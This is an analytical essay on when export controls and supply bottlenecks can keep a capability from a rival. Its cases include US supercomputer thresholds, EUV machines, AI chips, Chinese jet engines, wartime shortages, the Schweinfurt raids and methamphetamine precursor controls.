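In April 2006, the United States replaced its formula for calculating computer performance, as described in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006). The rule followed an agreement in the Wassenaar Arrangement, a forum where exporting countries coordinate their controls. The new formula measured performance in "weighted teraflops" and gave more weight to vector machines, whose processors apply one operation to a whole list of numbers at once. It was meant to separate special-order supercomputers from machines built with ordinary parts, and the president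 set the new limit at 0.75 weighted teraflops, according to GAO.

This brought the control closer to something still scarce, but it did not make clusters controllable. The June 2006 TOP500 list included a machine with a peak speed of about 4 teraflops at Galactic Computing, a company in Shenzhen. The limit was set in weighted teraflops, a different unit, so the comparison is approximate.

### Whether a moving limit was the plan

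Defenders of the policy can reply that raising the limit was not a failure. If the aim was to keep the United States ahead, the limit had to rise as computers improved, and the relevant measure was the gap between the computers Americans could use and those their rivals could buy.

Good evidence suggests that officials expected to adjust the limit. A 1997 law, reproduced in the U.S. Code, set it at 2,000 MTOPS but allowed for a different level later. An appendix to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) had already called fixed limits obsolete and suggested indexing them. Goodman and colleagues wanted a review every year. According to GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006), the policy was meant to keep the highest-end systems from potential adversaries while letting American companies compete elsewhere.

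But the gap between the limit and the machines that anyone could get varied. In mid-1995 the limit was 1,500 MTOPS, about a third of the lowest level that Goodman and colleagues considered enforceable. The 1996 limit for military buyers was still below that level, and officials could not explain to GAO how they had chosen it. Officials set the August 2000 limit slightly above a 26,000-MTOPS machine that they expected to be widely available within months, which fits the defence better, but they still ignored clusters.

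In 2002 the government seems to have raised the limit too early. It justified the increase to 190,000 MTOPS by naming ten companies that it expected to sell computers of about that power soon. GAO contacted all ten and found that only one, Unisys, was making such a machine in May 2002. The other Wassenaar countries still had a limit of 28,000 MTOPS. The State Department replied that clusters had made the controls ineffective anyway. That may have been true for some uses, but it did not make the forecast correct.

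It is also unclear how often the limit prevented a sale. In the 1995 fiscal year the Commerce Department approved 395 licences for high-performance computers and refused one, though exporters withdrew dozens of other applications. In 2001 it received 16 applications for machines at or above 85,000 MTOPS and approved 15, including six for China. Some companies may have expected a refusal and not applied. Still, for many buyers the limit probably meant paperwork and conditions rather than denial. The conditions were hard to enforce. By January 2002 more than 700 checks on computers in China were overdue, and a standard check could confirm a computer's location but not how it was being used.

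The reply is weakest for dangers that don't depend on having the best machine. In a 2001 study, the agency that runs the American nuclear weapons programme concluded that computers of 10,000 MTOPS or more would be of significant use to Chinese weapon designers. By then the limit was well above 10,000 MTOPS, so the control no longer applied to a computer of that speed. By 2002 computers at or below the new limit could meet 98% of the Defense Department's own military computing needs.

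The Commerce Department offered a different defence, telling GAO that computers were not a "choke point" for military production because a country also needed many other skills and technologies. If so, raising the limit did little harm because the control had been doing little good.

The same industry did have a bottleneck, the microprocessor. Goodman and colleagues noted that a leading microprocessor cost billions of dollars to develop and manufacture, and that nearly all the ones used in these machines came from American companies or their licensees. But the companies could recover that money only by selling the chips in huge numbers, which made them impossible to track. A high cost of entry therefore does not guarantee that an input can be controlled.

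### Six items on the same traits

The table applies these traits to six items from nuclear weapons, chips and AI. "Helps" means the trait makes an item easier to withhold, and "hurts" means it makes the item harder to withhold. The scores are judgements, and the traits have to be read somewhat loosely to fit items that are not computers. Upgrading, for example, includes combining small amounts into a larger one.

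| | Size | Price | Number to track | Upgrading | Sales channels | Foreign makers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fissile stockpile | Hurts | Helps | Helps | Hurts | Helps | Mixed |
| EUV machine | Helps | Helps | Helps | Helps | Helps | Helps |
| AI chip | Hurts | Hurts | Hurts | Hurts | Hurts | Mixed |
| Large data centre | Helps | Helps | Helps | Hurts | Helps | Mixed |
| Design document | Hurts | Hurts | Hurts | Hurts | Hurts | Hurts |
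| Model architecture | Hurts | Hurts | Hurts | Hurts | Hurts | Hurts |

The EUV machine most resembles a Cold War supercomputer, while the AI chip has much in common with the workstations of 1995. But comparing their traits doesn't account for how many units the denied party needs. Training a leading AI model takes many thousands of chips, so a control on chips can still work despite some smuggling, unlike a control on a design.

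## What it means for an input's cost not to fall

Microprocessors in the 1990s were expensive to develop but cheap to buy, so whether they were a costly input depended on whose cost one meant. The argument for controlling bottlenecks is ambiguous in the same way, because "its cost does not fall" can refer to four different costs.

### Four costs that move separately

| Cost | What it measures | How it can part from the others |
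|---|---|---|
| Unit price | What a buyer pays for one unit of the input | A lithography machine gets dearer while the transistors it prints get cheaper |
| Required amount | How much of the input one unit of the capability needs | Matching a given AI model takes less computing each year, even if chip prices are steady |
| Entry cost | What a newcomer must spend, in money and years, to make the input for itself | A microprocessor gets cheaper to buy while a new maker still needs billions to develop one |
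| Frontier cost | What a producer must spend to keep up with the best version available | A leading training run gets dearer while any fixed level of AI performance gets cheaper |

Different measures of an input's cost can diverge widely. ASML's EUV machines cost about $180 million each and the newest version about $380 million, according to *ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China* (Gilli, Gilli and colleagues, 2026). But the price of a transistor fell by about 39% a year over the 38 years of data used in *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015). Both can happen because a newer machine prints far more transistors. An official would therefore think the barrier was rising or falling fast depending on whether they followed machine prices or transistor prices.

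### Why entry cost usually decides shelf life

A denied party can either buy an input, perhaps from a smuggler, or learn to make it. If it buys, it pays the unit price times the required amount. If it makes the input, it pays the entry cost first and then the cost of producing each unit. A control that works prevents the party from buying the input, so the entry cost matters most.

Suppose a country needs 100 machines. Learning to build them costs $10 billion, and each one then costs $10 million to make, for a total of $11 billion. Halving the production cost would save $500 million, or less than 5% of the total, while halving the cost of learning to build them would save $5 billion, or about 45%.

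A high entry cost protects a control only while a country needs more of the input than it can smuggle. If better methods mean that the country needs only five machines, it may be able to smuggle those five and never pay the entry cost. For inputs that many people already sell, such as AI chips, the unit price and the required amount may matter more than the cost of building a chip industry.

The frontier cost matters mainly in a race for the lead, because it can keep a rival behind for decades even as the rival acquires every older capability.

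Entry cost also includes time. The formula for shelf life assumed that the denied party has the capability on the day it can afford it. If learning takes another ten years, the control lasts ten years longer, and a larger budget may not shorten that time much. *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli 2019) cites estimates that shipyard workers take six to eight years to reach 90% of their best productivity. The hardest jobs in submarine design require a doctorate and at least ten years of experience.

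### Why tightly coupled designs get cheaper slowly

Production costs often fall by a fixed percentage, typically 20%, each time total output doubles. At that rate, the 200th unit costs 80% as much as the 100th. Cost is proportional to y^(−α), where y is total output so far and α is the learning exponent. Costs fall faster when α is larger.

McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009), in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, proposed a reason why α differs between technologies. They treat a technology as a set of components, each with its own cost. Changing one component affects d components in all: itself and d − 1 others that depend on it. Progress then happens by trial and error:

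1. Pick a component at random.
2. Find all the components that a change to it would affect.
3. Draw a new random cost for each of them.
4. Keep the new costs if their sum is lower than before, and otherwise discard them.

Suppose that components are independent (d = 1) and that each attempt to improve one draws a new cost between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. If a component's cost is now 0.1, one attempt in ten lowers it. At 0.01, only one in a hundred does. Improvements become rarer as the cost falls, and the cost ends up inversely proportional to the number of attempts.

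If d components must change together, their new costs have to beat the old total jointly. Halving the total then makes the next improvement 2^d times rarer, which means twice as rare for one component and about a thousand times as rare for ten. After many attempts, the learning exponent settles at

α = 1/(γd*)

Here γ measures how hard it is to improve a single component. The chance of drawing a cost below c is proportional to c^γ, so all costs are equally likely when γ = 1. The design complexity is d*. If every component affects the same number of others, d* equals d. Otherwise, each component has a smallest group of components through which it can improve, and d* is the size of the largest such group. A single component that can improve only alongside many others will eventually limit how fast the whole technology improves.

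The table compares a simple technology with a tightly coupled one, taking γ = 1. The middle column is close to the typical figure of 20%.

| | Simple (d* = 1) | Moderate (d* = 3) | Tightly coupled (d* = 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning exponent | 1 | 0.33 | 0.1 |
| Fall in cost when attempts double | 50% | 21% | 7% |
| Increase in attempts needed to halve the cost | 2-fold | 8-fold | 1,024-fold |
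| Years to close a hundredfold gap if total attempts grow 40% a year | 14 | 41 | 137 |

No industry grows by 40% a year for a century, so the last figure really means that learning alone would not close the gap.

An EUV machine is probably near the tightly coupled end. Gilli and colleagues describe the main difficulty as getting each part to work despite the heat, vibration and contamination from all the others. Even passing traffic can shake the machine out of tolerance unless engineers isolate it.

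McNerney and colleagues acknowledge that their model is a simplification. Real engineers don't search at random, and they can lower d* by redesigning a product so that fewer parts depend on each other. McNerney and colleagues proposed comparing engineers' charts of which parts affect which with cost histories, but they didn't carry out the test, and γ is hard to measure separately. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) criticises this family of models for ignoring the exchange between science and technology. That omission matters for controls because a scientific discovery can make an old design irrelevant.

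Tight coupling slows progress for everyone, so it also makes the leader's head start worth less, which weakens the model as a defense of controls. A newcomer with a hundredth of the leader's experience would face costs 100 times the leader's if d* = 1, but only about 1.6 times if d* = 10. The model can explain why an input stays expensive, but not why a rich newcomer would be unable to make it at all.

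### Physical floors and small markets

Most real products need some minimum of material and energy, so their costs cannot keep falling towards zero as they can in the model. If that minimum makes up 60% of today's cost, learning can cut the cost by at most 40%. Scarcity can also keep costs from falling. Farmer and Lafond report that the price of coal, adjusted for inflation, has moved within a factor of about three over 150 years with no long-term trend. Mining methods improved a great deal in that time, but miners had presumably used up the easiest seams.

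A minimum cost usually applies to only one method of production. For example, the energy needs of early uranium enrichment seemed to be a fixed barrier until the gas centrifuge, which uses far less power, lowered the cost of entry.

Small markets keep costs high because makers have few units to learn from. A firm that produces 20 machines a year takes five years to raise its total output from 100 to 200, ten more to reach 400 and another twenty to reach 800. If each doubling cuts the cost by 20%, it falls by about half over those 35 years. A firm whose total output doubled every two years would achieve the same reduction in six years.

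This makes specialised military equipment and factory tools better candidates for control than consumer goods. A control can also weaken if somebody finds a mass market for the input.

### Skill that nobody has written down

Entry would cost much less if a newcomer could start with everything the leader had learned. It can't, because some of that knowledge is tacit, which is the kind the Defense Science Board wanted to protect in 1976.

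In 1995 Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, who studied how weapon designers work, applied the idea to nuclear weapons and summarised their argument in The Independent. The physicists who planned the first bomb expected producing uranium or plutonium to be the hard part. Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the Los Alamos laboratory because designing the weapon would be too easy. Los Alamos eventually needed several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if weapon designers stopped work and trained no successors, nuclear weapons would in a limited sense be "uninvented", and a later builder would have to reinvent much of the craft.

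The United States experienced this on a small scale with Fogbank, a material in its nuclear warheads. As Gilli and Gilli recount, it had made the material in the 1980s but kept few records, and almost all the experts had left by the time it needed more. Making Fogbank again took ten years and more than $90 million.

This complicates the usual comparison between fissile material and weapon designs, which is based on the idea that anyone can copy a design almost for free. The skill needed to turn a design into a working weapon is still expensive to acquire. A shortage of that skill may therefore explain some of the apparent success of controls on fissile material. But the Los Alamos staff were inventing the first bomb, and the United States wanted Fogbank to match an existing design. A country that already knows a bomb can work, and would accept a crude one, may need much less skill.

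Unlike most costs, the cost of tacit knowledge can also rise if nobody uses it. In 2017 the US Air Force estimated that it would cost $10 billion to restart production of the F-22, a stealth fighter that the United States had stopped making six years earlier. That was a quarter of the original procurement cost of 194 aircraft. Some of the money would probably have gone on tools and suppliers rather than on recovering lost skill.

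### Jet engines as the hard case

Advanced jet engines combine nearly all of these obstacles. Fighters use turbofans, in which hot gas spins a turbine that drives a fan at the front. Gilli and Gilli note that an error of a tenth of a millimetre in the gap around a spinning part can affect the whole engine's performance, and that only a handful of companies know how to build these engines.

They use engines in a broader argument about why copying weapons has become harder. In their account, imitation is cheap only when a country's existing industry can do the work and the leader's know-how spreads easily. Both conditions were common a century ago. During the First World War, for example, Rolls-Royce was delivering a reliable aircraft engine within a year of entering the business. Combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s but about 300,000 in the 2010s, and the knowledge needed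 to fit them together became divided across large organisations. More than 6,000 engineers worked on the F-35, a newer American stealth fighter, so a spy who recruited one of them would get only a small part of their combined knowledge.

This argument is more convincing when it rests on how interdependent the components are than on how many there are. In the model by McNerney and colleagues, adding components delays progress at first but does not change the long-run rate, which depends on how many must change together. Gilli and Gilli give better evidence of this interdependence. They note that a jet fighter's subsystems are so closely integrated that engineers often can't separate them into independent modules, which makes taking the aircraft apart much less informative.

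Gilli and Gilli test their argument on two cases. In one, Britain commissioned *Dreadnought* in 1906, a battleship that made all existing ones obsolete. Germany matched it within three to five years, although the German navy had ignored intelligence about the ship and obstructed research on the type of turbine it used.

China began work on a stealth fighter in the late 1990s and had far more help. Hackers took about fifty terabytes of data, including American stealth designs, China acquired the wreck of an American stealth aircraft shot down over Serbia, and Russian engineers taught Chinese workers to assemble Russian fighters. The resulting J-20 entered service in 2017, roughly twenty years after the project began. The F-22 had taken about as long, so copying seems to have saved China no time. It didn't save a great deal of money either. A J-20 cost an estimated $100 million to $120 million,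 against $143 million for an F-22. Gilli and Gilli put the saving at 14% to 20%, though those prices imply 16% to 30%.

The engine was the weakest part. China spent about $22 billion between 2010 and 2015 developing one for its combat aircraft. An engine intended for the J-20 exploded in a ground test in 2015, and early J-20s flew with older Russian or Chinese engines. At one point, the Chinese engines in an earlier fighter reportedly needed an overhaul every 30 flight hours, compared with every 400 hours for those in the Russian aircraft it copied.

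In *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can't Steal Its Way* (2019), Mauro Gilli told the journalist Franz-Stefan Gady that the most common objection was that a country with enough political will would find a way. He replied that will does not shorten the time needed to master production techniques, pointing out that China had been working on this type of engine since the 1980s. Money and foreign help weren't enough for Japan either. After decades of building weapons with the United States, it produced the F-2, a fighter based on the American F-16. One scholar judged the F-2 no better than the F-16 and at least twice as expensive.

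Robert Farley, a political scientist, raised a more difficult objection. According to the Gillis' reply in *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (The Diplomat, 2019), he pointed out that China was behind the United States in stealth but ahead of every other country. If that is right, a determined government can enter the field within a generation, even if it can't catch the leader. Horowitz, Pasandideh and colleagues also debated the article with the Gillis in *Correspondence* (2019). The article had criticised Michael Horowitz, among other scholars, for writing that specific military technologies are not difficult to copy.

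Part of the difference between Germany's three years and China's twenty may reflect how far behind each country started, rather than how complex the product was. Germany had little experience of building battleships, but it had excellent steel and chemical industries, and the steelmaker Krupp's armour was better than Britain's. China's experience of making combat aircraft was limited to Soviet designs from the 1950s and 1960s.

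The evidence since 2019 has become less favourable to the Gillis. In December 2026 the state-owned Aero Engine Corporation of China displayed a new high-thrust fighter engine, the Tianshan, at the Zhuhai air show. *China's new-generation high-thrust Tianshan turbofan engine reaches internationally advanced standards* (Liang, 2026) reports the company's claim that the engine's overall performance had reached an advanced international level. State television reported that China's advanced fighters already used it. The performance claim comes from the manufacturer through state media, so it deserves some scepticism. But *Rising dragon, slumbering Sam*, an article in the Australian publication The Strategist, also concluded that China's long effort to build military engines was paying off.

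Airliner engines are a harder test because airlines need them to run for many hours at low cost. The Strategist notes that Western military engines now depend on a huge supply chain that airlines pay for, and that China hardly has a civil engine industry. Sun Yu (2026) reports in *Science and Technology Daily* that the company also displayed two airliner engines at Zhuhai, but the display does not show that airlines are using them. In *Why Jet Engines Aren't "Made In China"* (May 2026), the commentator Aakash Japi still described the programme as a failure after some fifty years of trying to match the West.

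If the Tianshan is as good as its maker says, China took about four decades from its first work on this type of engine to reach that level, and got there some twenty years after the F-22 entered service. Those delays are long by the standards of technology controls, but they do not measure what any control achieved, because China had access to Rolls-Royce and Russian engines for much of that time. The entry cost seems to have caused most of the delay even though foreign technology kept reaching China, which is why relying on that cost is so attractive.

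The delay also did not keep China from having a stealth fighter, because China put the J-20 into service with weaker engines and accepted the loss in performance. A bottleneck in the best version of an input may only lower the quality of the finished product.

### Whether a flat cost will stay flat

A government choosing a control point needs to know what an input will cost in ten or twenty years. Farmer and Lafond tested how well simple cost forecasts would have worked for 53 technologies, including chemicals, computer hardware and energy equipment. For each forecast, they picked a past date and assumed that the average yearly change in cost over the previous five years would continue. They made more than 6,000 forecasts, up to 20 years ahead, and compared them with actual costs.

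They treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift, which means that each year's change is a steady trend plus a random shock. The shocks accumulate, so forecasts get worse with distance. In the simplest version, the typical squared error grows in proportion to

τ + τ²/m

where τ is the number of years ahead and m is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the trend. The first term comes from future shocks and the second from errors in the estimated trend. A forecaster with a short record therefore does badly at long range, because a small mistake about the trend is repeated every year.

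The actual errors grew at about the predicted rate but were larger, because a year in which costs fell unusually fast or slowly tended to be followed by another like it. Farmer and Lafond adjusted for this and could then predict how wrong their forecasts were likely to be. Trends sometimes broke, but not often enough to make the method useless. For forecasts more than 11 years ahead, there was some evidence that costs fell more slowly than predicted, which would favour the defenders of controls.

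Their method roughly estimates how far a flat cost might drift. Suppose an input's cost has shown no trend over 20 years and an analyst forecasts it ten years ahead. If the yearly shocks are about 5%, as they were for gasoline, a 95% range runs from roughly 0.6 to 1.7 times today's cost. If they are about 17%, as for American corn, the range runs from about one-sixth of today's cost to six times it. In the second case, a hundredfold gap could shrink to sixteenfold through cost changes alone, and a tenfold gap could almost disappear. A large initial gap therefore helps protect against a bad forecast.

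Farmer and Lafond did not test technologies with flat costs. They began with 66 technologies and, because they were interested in progress, dropped the 13 whose costs had not clearly improved, including crude oil, corn and nuclear electricity. Their results show that falling costs tend to keep falling. A government relying on a bottleneck most needs to know how often a cost that has been flat for decades suddenly starts to drop, and the results don't show that.

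In the model by McNerney and colleagues, if a single component holds back a whole technology, the cost can stay almost level for a long time and then fall sharply when someone improves that component. A long flat record could therefore mean that the cost has reached a floor or that nobody has found the next improvement yet, and the price history alone may not show which.

Expert judgement has not been a reliable alternative. Farmer and Lafond note that, for several decades, forecasts of American nuclear power costs were too low by a factor of about three. The experts expected a cost barrier to fall and it did not. Such errors can also lead governments to give up on a bottleneck too early.

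Entry cost, which matters most for shelf life, is even harder to forecast because it has the least data. Sales produce price data every year, but an outsider learns what it costs to enter an industry only when somebody tries. For EUV machines or fighter engines, there may be one or two attempts in a generation. These are often secret and subsidised, and the figures that emerge are rarely comparable.

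Analysts can still look for the features that tend to keep entry costs high, such as tightly coupled parts, a small market and skills held by a few large organisations. But these features describe the existing way of making the input, so a forecast that its cost will stay flat assumes that nobody will find another way. Gilli and colleagues think China's most rational bet against ASML is to invest in a different way of producing extreme ultraviolet light, for example with particle accelerators. None of the alternatives is close to replacing ASML's machines, but a new method would make much of the company's accumulated experience less valuable.

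## Substitutes and rival suppliers

A party denied an input can get around the bottleneck by finding a new way to make the input, using less of it, replacing it with something else or buying it from another supplier. Mancur Olson, an American economist, argued in the early 1960s that people make such adjustments so readily that almost no good is essential. If Olson was right, most bottlenecks constrain the denied party less than they appear to.

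### Why almost no good is essential

Olson wanted to know why blockades and bombing so often did less damage than military planners expected. In *The Economics of the Wartime Shortage* (1963), he asked how Britain, which relied heavily on imported food, avoided famine during the Napoleonic Wars and both world wars.

According to a VoxEU column on Olson's work, Britain imported more than three-quarters of its wheat, flour, butter, cheese and sugar before the Second World War, and nearly two-thirds of its calories came from abroad. By 1942, food imports had fallen to half their rate in the first months of the war. Yet the average person ate about as many calories as before, and after a dip in late 1939 the country's food stocks never fell below their pre-war level.

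Olson's explanation was that every good has many uses, some vital and some trivial, so "necessity" describes a particular use rather than the good itself. When food runs short, people give up the least important uses first, so the first tonne they lose matters much less than the last one would. Before a shortage, people have balanced their spending, so the last pound they spend on food is worth about as much to them as the last pound they spend on anything else.

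This implies that wealth can protect a country better than self-sufficiency. Some countries entered the war growing nearly all their own food and still struggled to feed people. They were poorer, so they had less to give up, or their economies were too fragmented to move food and labour to where they were needed.

Olson expected economic warfare to fail mainly when the target was rich and lost only part of its supply. Germany lost too much of its oil in 1944. It had little oil of its own and had already built a synthetic oil industry to compensate. In August it lost access to Romania's oilfields, and repeated bombing pushed the output of the synthetic plants below what the country was using. By December, the plan for the Ardennes offensive depended on capturing Allied fuel.

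Those two conditions limit how far Olson's argument applies to technology controls. A country cannot get highly enriched uranium for a nuclear weapons programme by diverting it from less important uses, unless it already has some in research reactors. Computer chips are more like wartime food, because a government that can get only a fraction of the chips it wants can divert chips from games companies to its military.

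### Measuring how replaceable an input is

The elasticity of substitution, usually written σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. If one input becomes 1% more expensive relative to another, buyers use σ% less of it relative to the other. The elasticity is high for two brands of petrol and close to zero for left and right shoes.

An input is strictly essential if nothing can be produced without it. In the standard model, where σ is constant however much of the input people use, an input is strictly essential whenever σ is 1 or lower. The table shows how much output falls when an input that made up 1% of costs becomes scarce and the supply of everything else stays the same.

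| Share of the input lost | σ = 0 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 1% | 0.7% | 0.6% |
| 90% | 90% | 8% | 2.3% | 1.4% |
| 99% | 99% | 50% | 4.5% | 1.8% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 2% |

At σ = 1 the input is strictly essential, but a producer can lose 99% of it and still make more than 95% as much as before. A small leak can therefore defeat a control on an essential input. Olson's evidence about food cannot settle whether denial works, because Britain lost about half its food imports, and the table shows that a 50% loss has a similar effect on output across values of σ unless σ is very close to zero.

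The elasticity also depends on how long people have to adjust. A factory that loses a component can do little in the first week except use up its stock. Within a year it may have redesigned the product, and within ten years it may have found another way to make the product. An elasticity estimated from everyday price changes is therefore a poor guide to the effects of a complete cut-off that lasts for years.

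### What a market share is worth

An input can be essential even though its individual suppliers are easy to replace. Nobody can make bread without flour, but a baker can usually buy it from another mill. The power to withhold an input therefore depends on a separate elasticity, which measures how well one supplier's version replaces another's.

Suppose a buyer uses versions of an input from several suppliers and the elasticity between them, σ, is above 1. In the standard model, the cost P of one unit of the combined input is given by

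P^(1 − σ) = the sum of a·p^(1 − σ) over all suppliers

where p is a supplier's price and a is a weight that reflects how useful its version is. Each supplier's term divided by the whole sum equals its share of the buyer's spending. If a group of suppliers with a combined share s stops selling, the sum shrinks to (1 − s) of its old value. The buyer's cost for the input is then multiplied by

(1 − s)^(−1/(σ − 1))

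Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, use this formula as part of their measure of how much pressure one country can put on another. The table gives some values.

| Share withheld | σ = 2 | σ = 5 | σ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5 times the cost | 1.5 times | 1.2 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 1.8 times | 1.3 times |
| 95% | 20 times | 2.1 times | 1.4 times |
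| 99% | 100 times | 3.2 times | 1.7 times |

A supplier's power rises steeply as it approaches complete control of the market, so even a small rival removes much of that power. At σ = 5, a supplier with 99% of the market can raise the buyer's cost by 216%. If a rival grows from 1% of the market to 10%, the supplier can raise the cost by only 78%. If the rival reaches 20%, the increase falls to 50%. Clayton and colleagues conclude that an alternative supplier with a tenth of the market is enough for a small or medium-sized economy to resist much of the pressure.

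The elasticity matters as much as the share. Clayton and colleagues use an elasticity of 6 for goods and 1.78 for financial services, which are harder to replace. With those values, losing suppliers that hold 90% of the market multiplies the cost of goods by about 1.6 and the cost of financial services by about 19. The United States and its allies often supply more than 80% or 90% of the financial services that a country buys from abroad, which helps explain why they impose financial sanctions so often.

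These multiples are small compared with the hundredfold gap used earlier to illustrate shelf life. At σ = 5, the controlling countries would need 99.999999% of the market to raise the denied party's cost a hundredfold. A large market share can therefore keep a determined state from a capability only if the remaining suppliers are very poor substitutes. Otherwise, the controlling countries need to control every supplier.

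The multiples also apply only to the price of the input, which may be a small part of the finished product's cost. If an input makes up 2% of that cost, more than tripling its price adds only about 4% to the total. A commercial buyer might barely notice that increase, and it would hardly matter to a government building a weapon.

The formula can also make a control look weaker than it is. It assumes that the remaining suppliers can sell as much as the buyer wants at the old price. This is reasonable for a small country, but if China lost 99% of its supply of an input, the firms supplying the other 1% could not replace it. The formula also gives the cost after the buyer has finished adjusting, and the cost in the first year may be much higher. Clayton and colleagues acknowledge that these elasticities are hard to estimate, and that broad trade categories can hide a country's dominance in a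 narrow input such as rare earths.

Market share measured at the wrong stage of production can mislead. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) points out that a second chip designer adds little security if both designers use the same factory. A rival may also sell an older product that does part of the job, such as a DUV lithography machine. An AI developer may avoid some training by copying a stronger model's outputs. Neither substitute would appear in the restricted item's market share.

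### How using a chokepoint weakens it

In 2019, the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman named this kind of power "weaponized interdependence". *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on supply chains and industrial policy, summarises the two ways they described for a state to exploit a central position in an economic network. The "chokepoint effect" is the ability to cut an adversary off from the network, and the "panopticon effect" is the ability to learn about an adversary from the trade or payments that pass through it. Farrell and Newman expected that states which had been targeted, or feared they would be, would try to leave such networks or rebuild them to be less vulnerable.

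After invading Crimea in 2014, Russia developed its own payment system and connected to Chinese ones. In *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World* (2026), Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger argue that this preparation helps explain why the much heavier financial sanctions after 2022 had a somewhat muted effect. Russia's oil and gas income probably helped too, so it is hard to know how much the payment systems mattered.

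They also used language models to search company earnings calls and analysts' reports for responses to economic pressure, and found that Chinese firms had responded to American chip controls by doing more research and development. This is direct evidence that withholding an input encourages people to look for a replacement. But it shows only that firms were trying to find one, and China was already spending heavily on chips before the controls.

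How soon such efforts succeed depends on factors that market share does not measure. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* lists the cost of switching suppliers, the time needed to approve a new one, the size of existing stocks and the time needed to build new capacity. If a new factory takes eighteen months to build, a buyer with two years of stock may never run short, while a buyer with one month of stock would be short for seventeen months.

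Clayton and colleagues conclude that a dominant country can gain by credibly promising to limit its coercion, because others then have less reason to pay for alternatives. It can also sell its exports cheaply so that foreign rivals never grow. Khan and Flynn used similar reasoning when they advised the United States to keep selling China finished chips.

This advice suits a government that wants bargaining power, since a threat can work without being carried out. A government that wants to stop a capability from spreading will find it much harder to follow, because the control works only if the government withholds the input.

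### Ball bearings in 1943

In 1943 Allied planners thought ball and roller bearings were a bottleneck in the German war economy. Nearly every vehicle, aircraft and machine tool used them, and factories around the town of Schweinfurt made about half of Germany's supply. Air Marshal Arthur Harris, who led the British bomber force, dismissed such bottlenecks as "panacea targets", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Cost of Schweinfurt*. He also doubted that his crews could find the town at night.

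The Americans attacked by day. On 17 August they sent 200 bombers to Schweinfurt and lost 36, and in September the factories there produced 35% of what they had before the raid. On 14 October the Americans sent 228 and lost 62. They could not sustain such losses and did not return for four months.

The raids did severe damage, but an official American survey after the war found no evidence of a measurable effect on essential war production. Bearing output took about a year to recover, returning to its earlier level by the autumn of 1944, so quick rebuilding cannot be the whole explanation. German industry also had to get by with fewer bearings in the meantime.

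It managed this partly by using up large stocks. Engineers also redesigned equipment to use other kinds of bearings. According to VoxEU, many German machines had been using ball bearings where plain ones, which have no rolling parts, would do just as well. This left more ball bearings for the machines that needed them. The government also gave one official sweeping powers to requisition workers and materials, and moved production to smaller sites. The bombs had damaged buildings much more than the machine tools inside them, which made rebuilding easier.

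Olson used the case to criticise planning models that assumed fixed proportions between inputs, as in the σ = 0 column above. In such a model, halving the supply of bearings halves tank production. The Germans had enough slack that the loss of bearings barely affected tank production.

But Germany already knew how to make bearings. It had the engineers, the designs and most of the machine tools, so it had paid the entry cost long before the raids. A country that has never made an input cannot recover by moving its factories. Schweinfurt is therefore better evidence that a rich industrial country can live with a shortage than that a newcomer can quickly learn to make a difficult input.

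The attacks also stopped for four months, which gave the Germans time to adapt. The Allies later bombed oil plants repeatedly until output collapsed, and aviation fuel had almost no other source. Planners sometimes made the opposite mistake and expected too much substitution. They never made German power stations a main target, partly because they overestimated how easily the grid could move electricity between regions. German officials worried throughout the war that the Allies would notice this weakness.

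### Methamphetamine precursors in 1995

A drug market offers a better test of denial, because denial there doesn't require bombing and researchers can track the price. Methamphetamine is easy to make from certain precursor chemicals, but making those chemicals requires a complex industrial process. Only a few firms supplied them, so American officials targeted those firms.

In mid-1995 the government shut down much of the supply. Dobkin and Nicosia (2009), in *The War on Drugs*, measured the effects in California, where methamphetamine use was unusually common. They compared hospital admissions, drug treatment, arrests and crime before and after the shutdown, adjusting for lasting differences between counties and the time of year.

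The immediate effect was to triple the price of methamphetamine and cut its purity from 90% to 20%. Hospital admissions related to amphetamines fell by half, and the share of arrestees who had used methamphetamine fell by 55%. But the price returned to its old level within four months, and purity had nearly recovered within eighteen.

Dobkin and Nicosia thought this might be the Drug Enforcement Administration's greatest success against the supply of a major illegal drug. They credited it to the small number of suppliers and doubted that it would be easy to repeat with cocaine or heroin, in a passage Shostack quotes in *It's hard to change a market*. So the advice to find a concentrated input worked as intended, but the effect wore off in a year and a half.

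Some users turned to other drugs while methamphetamine was scarce. Porreca (2024), in *Drug Market Crackdowns*, a lecture on this research, notes that hospital admissions involving cocaine, opioids and marijuana rose during the shortage. Dobkin and Nicosia also found no substantial fall in property or violent crime. A control can make its target scarce and still fail to achieve its larger purpose if people have another way to get what they want.

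The supply recovered because the precursors had lawful uses and many possible sources. *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?* (Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg, 2013) reviews four federal laws passed between 1988 and 2000. Each law restricted only some of the products containing the chemicals, and each time producers switched to the unrestricted ones. Some eventually turned to ordinary cold medicines. According to DEA testimony, Canada became a source of supply after enforcement reduced the illegal trade inside the United States. Although the precursors were hard to make, so many people bought them for ordinary reasons that they were difficult to withhold, as microprocessors were in the 1990s.

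Later controls on cold medicines more clearly failed to reduce drug use. Between 2004 and 2006, 35 states limited how much of these medicines a customer could buy. Dobkin and colleagues compared states that acted at different times, which helps separate the effect of the laws from national trends. The number of illegal laboratories fell by 36%, but they found no rise in the drug's price or change in its consumption. The laws mostly removed small producers, and imports from Mexico increased at about the same time.

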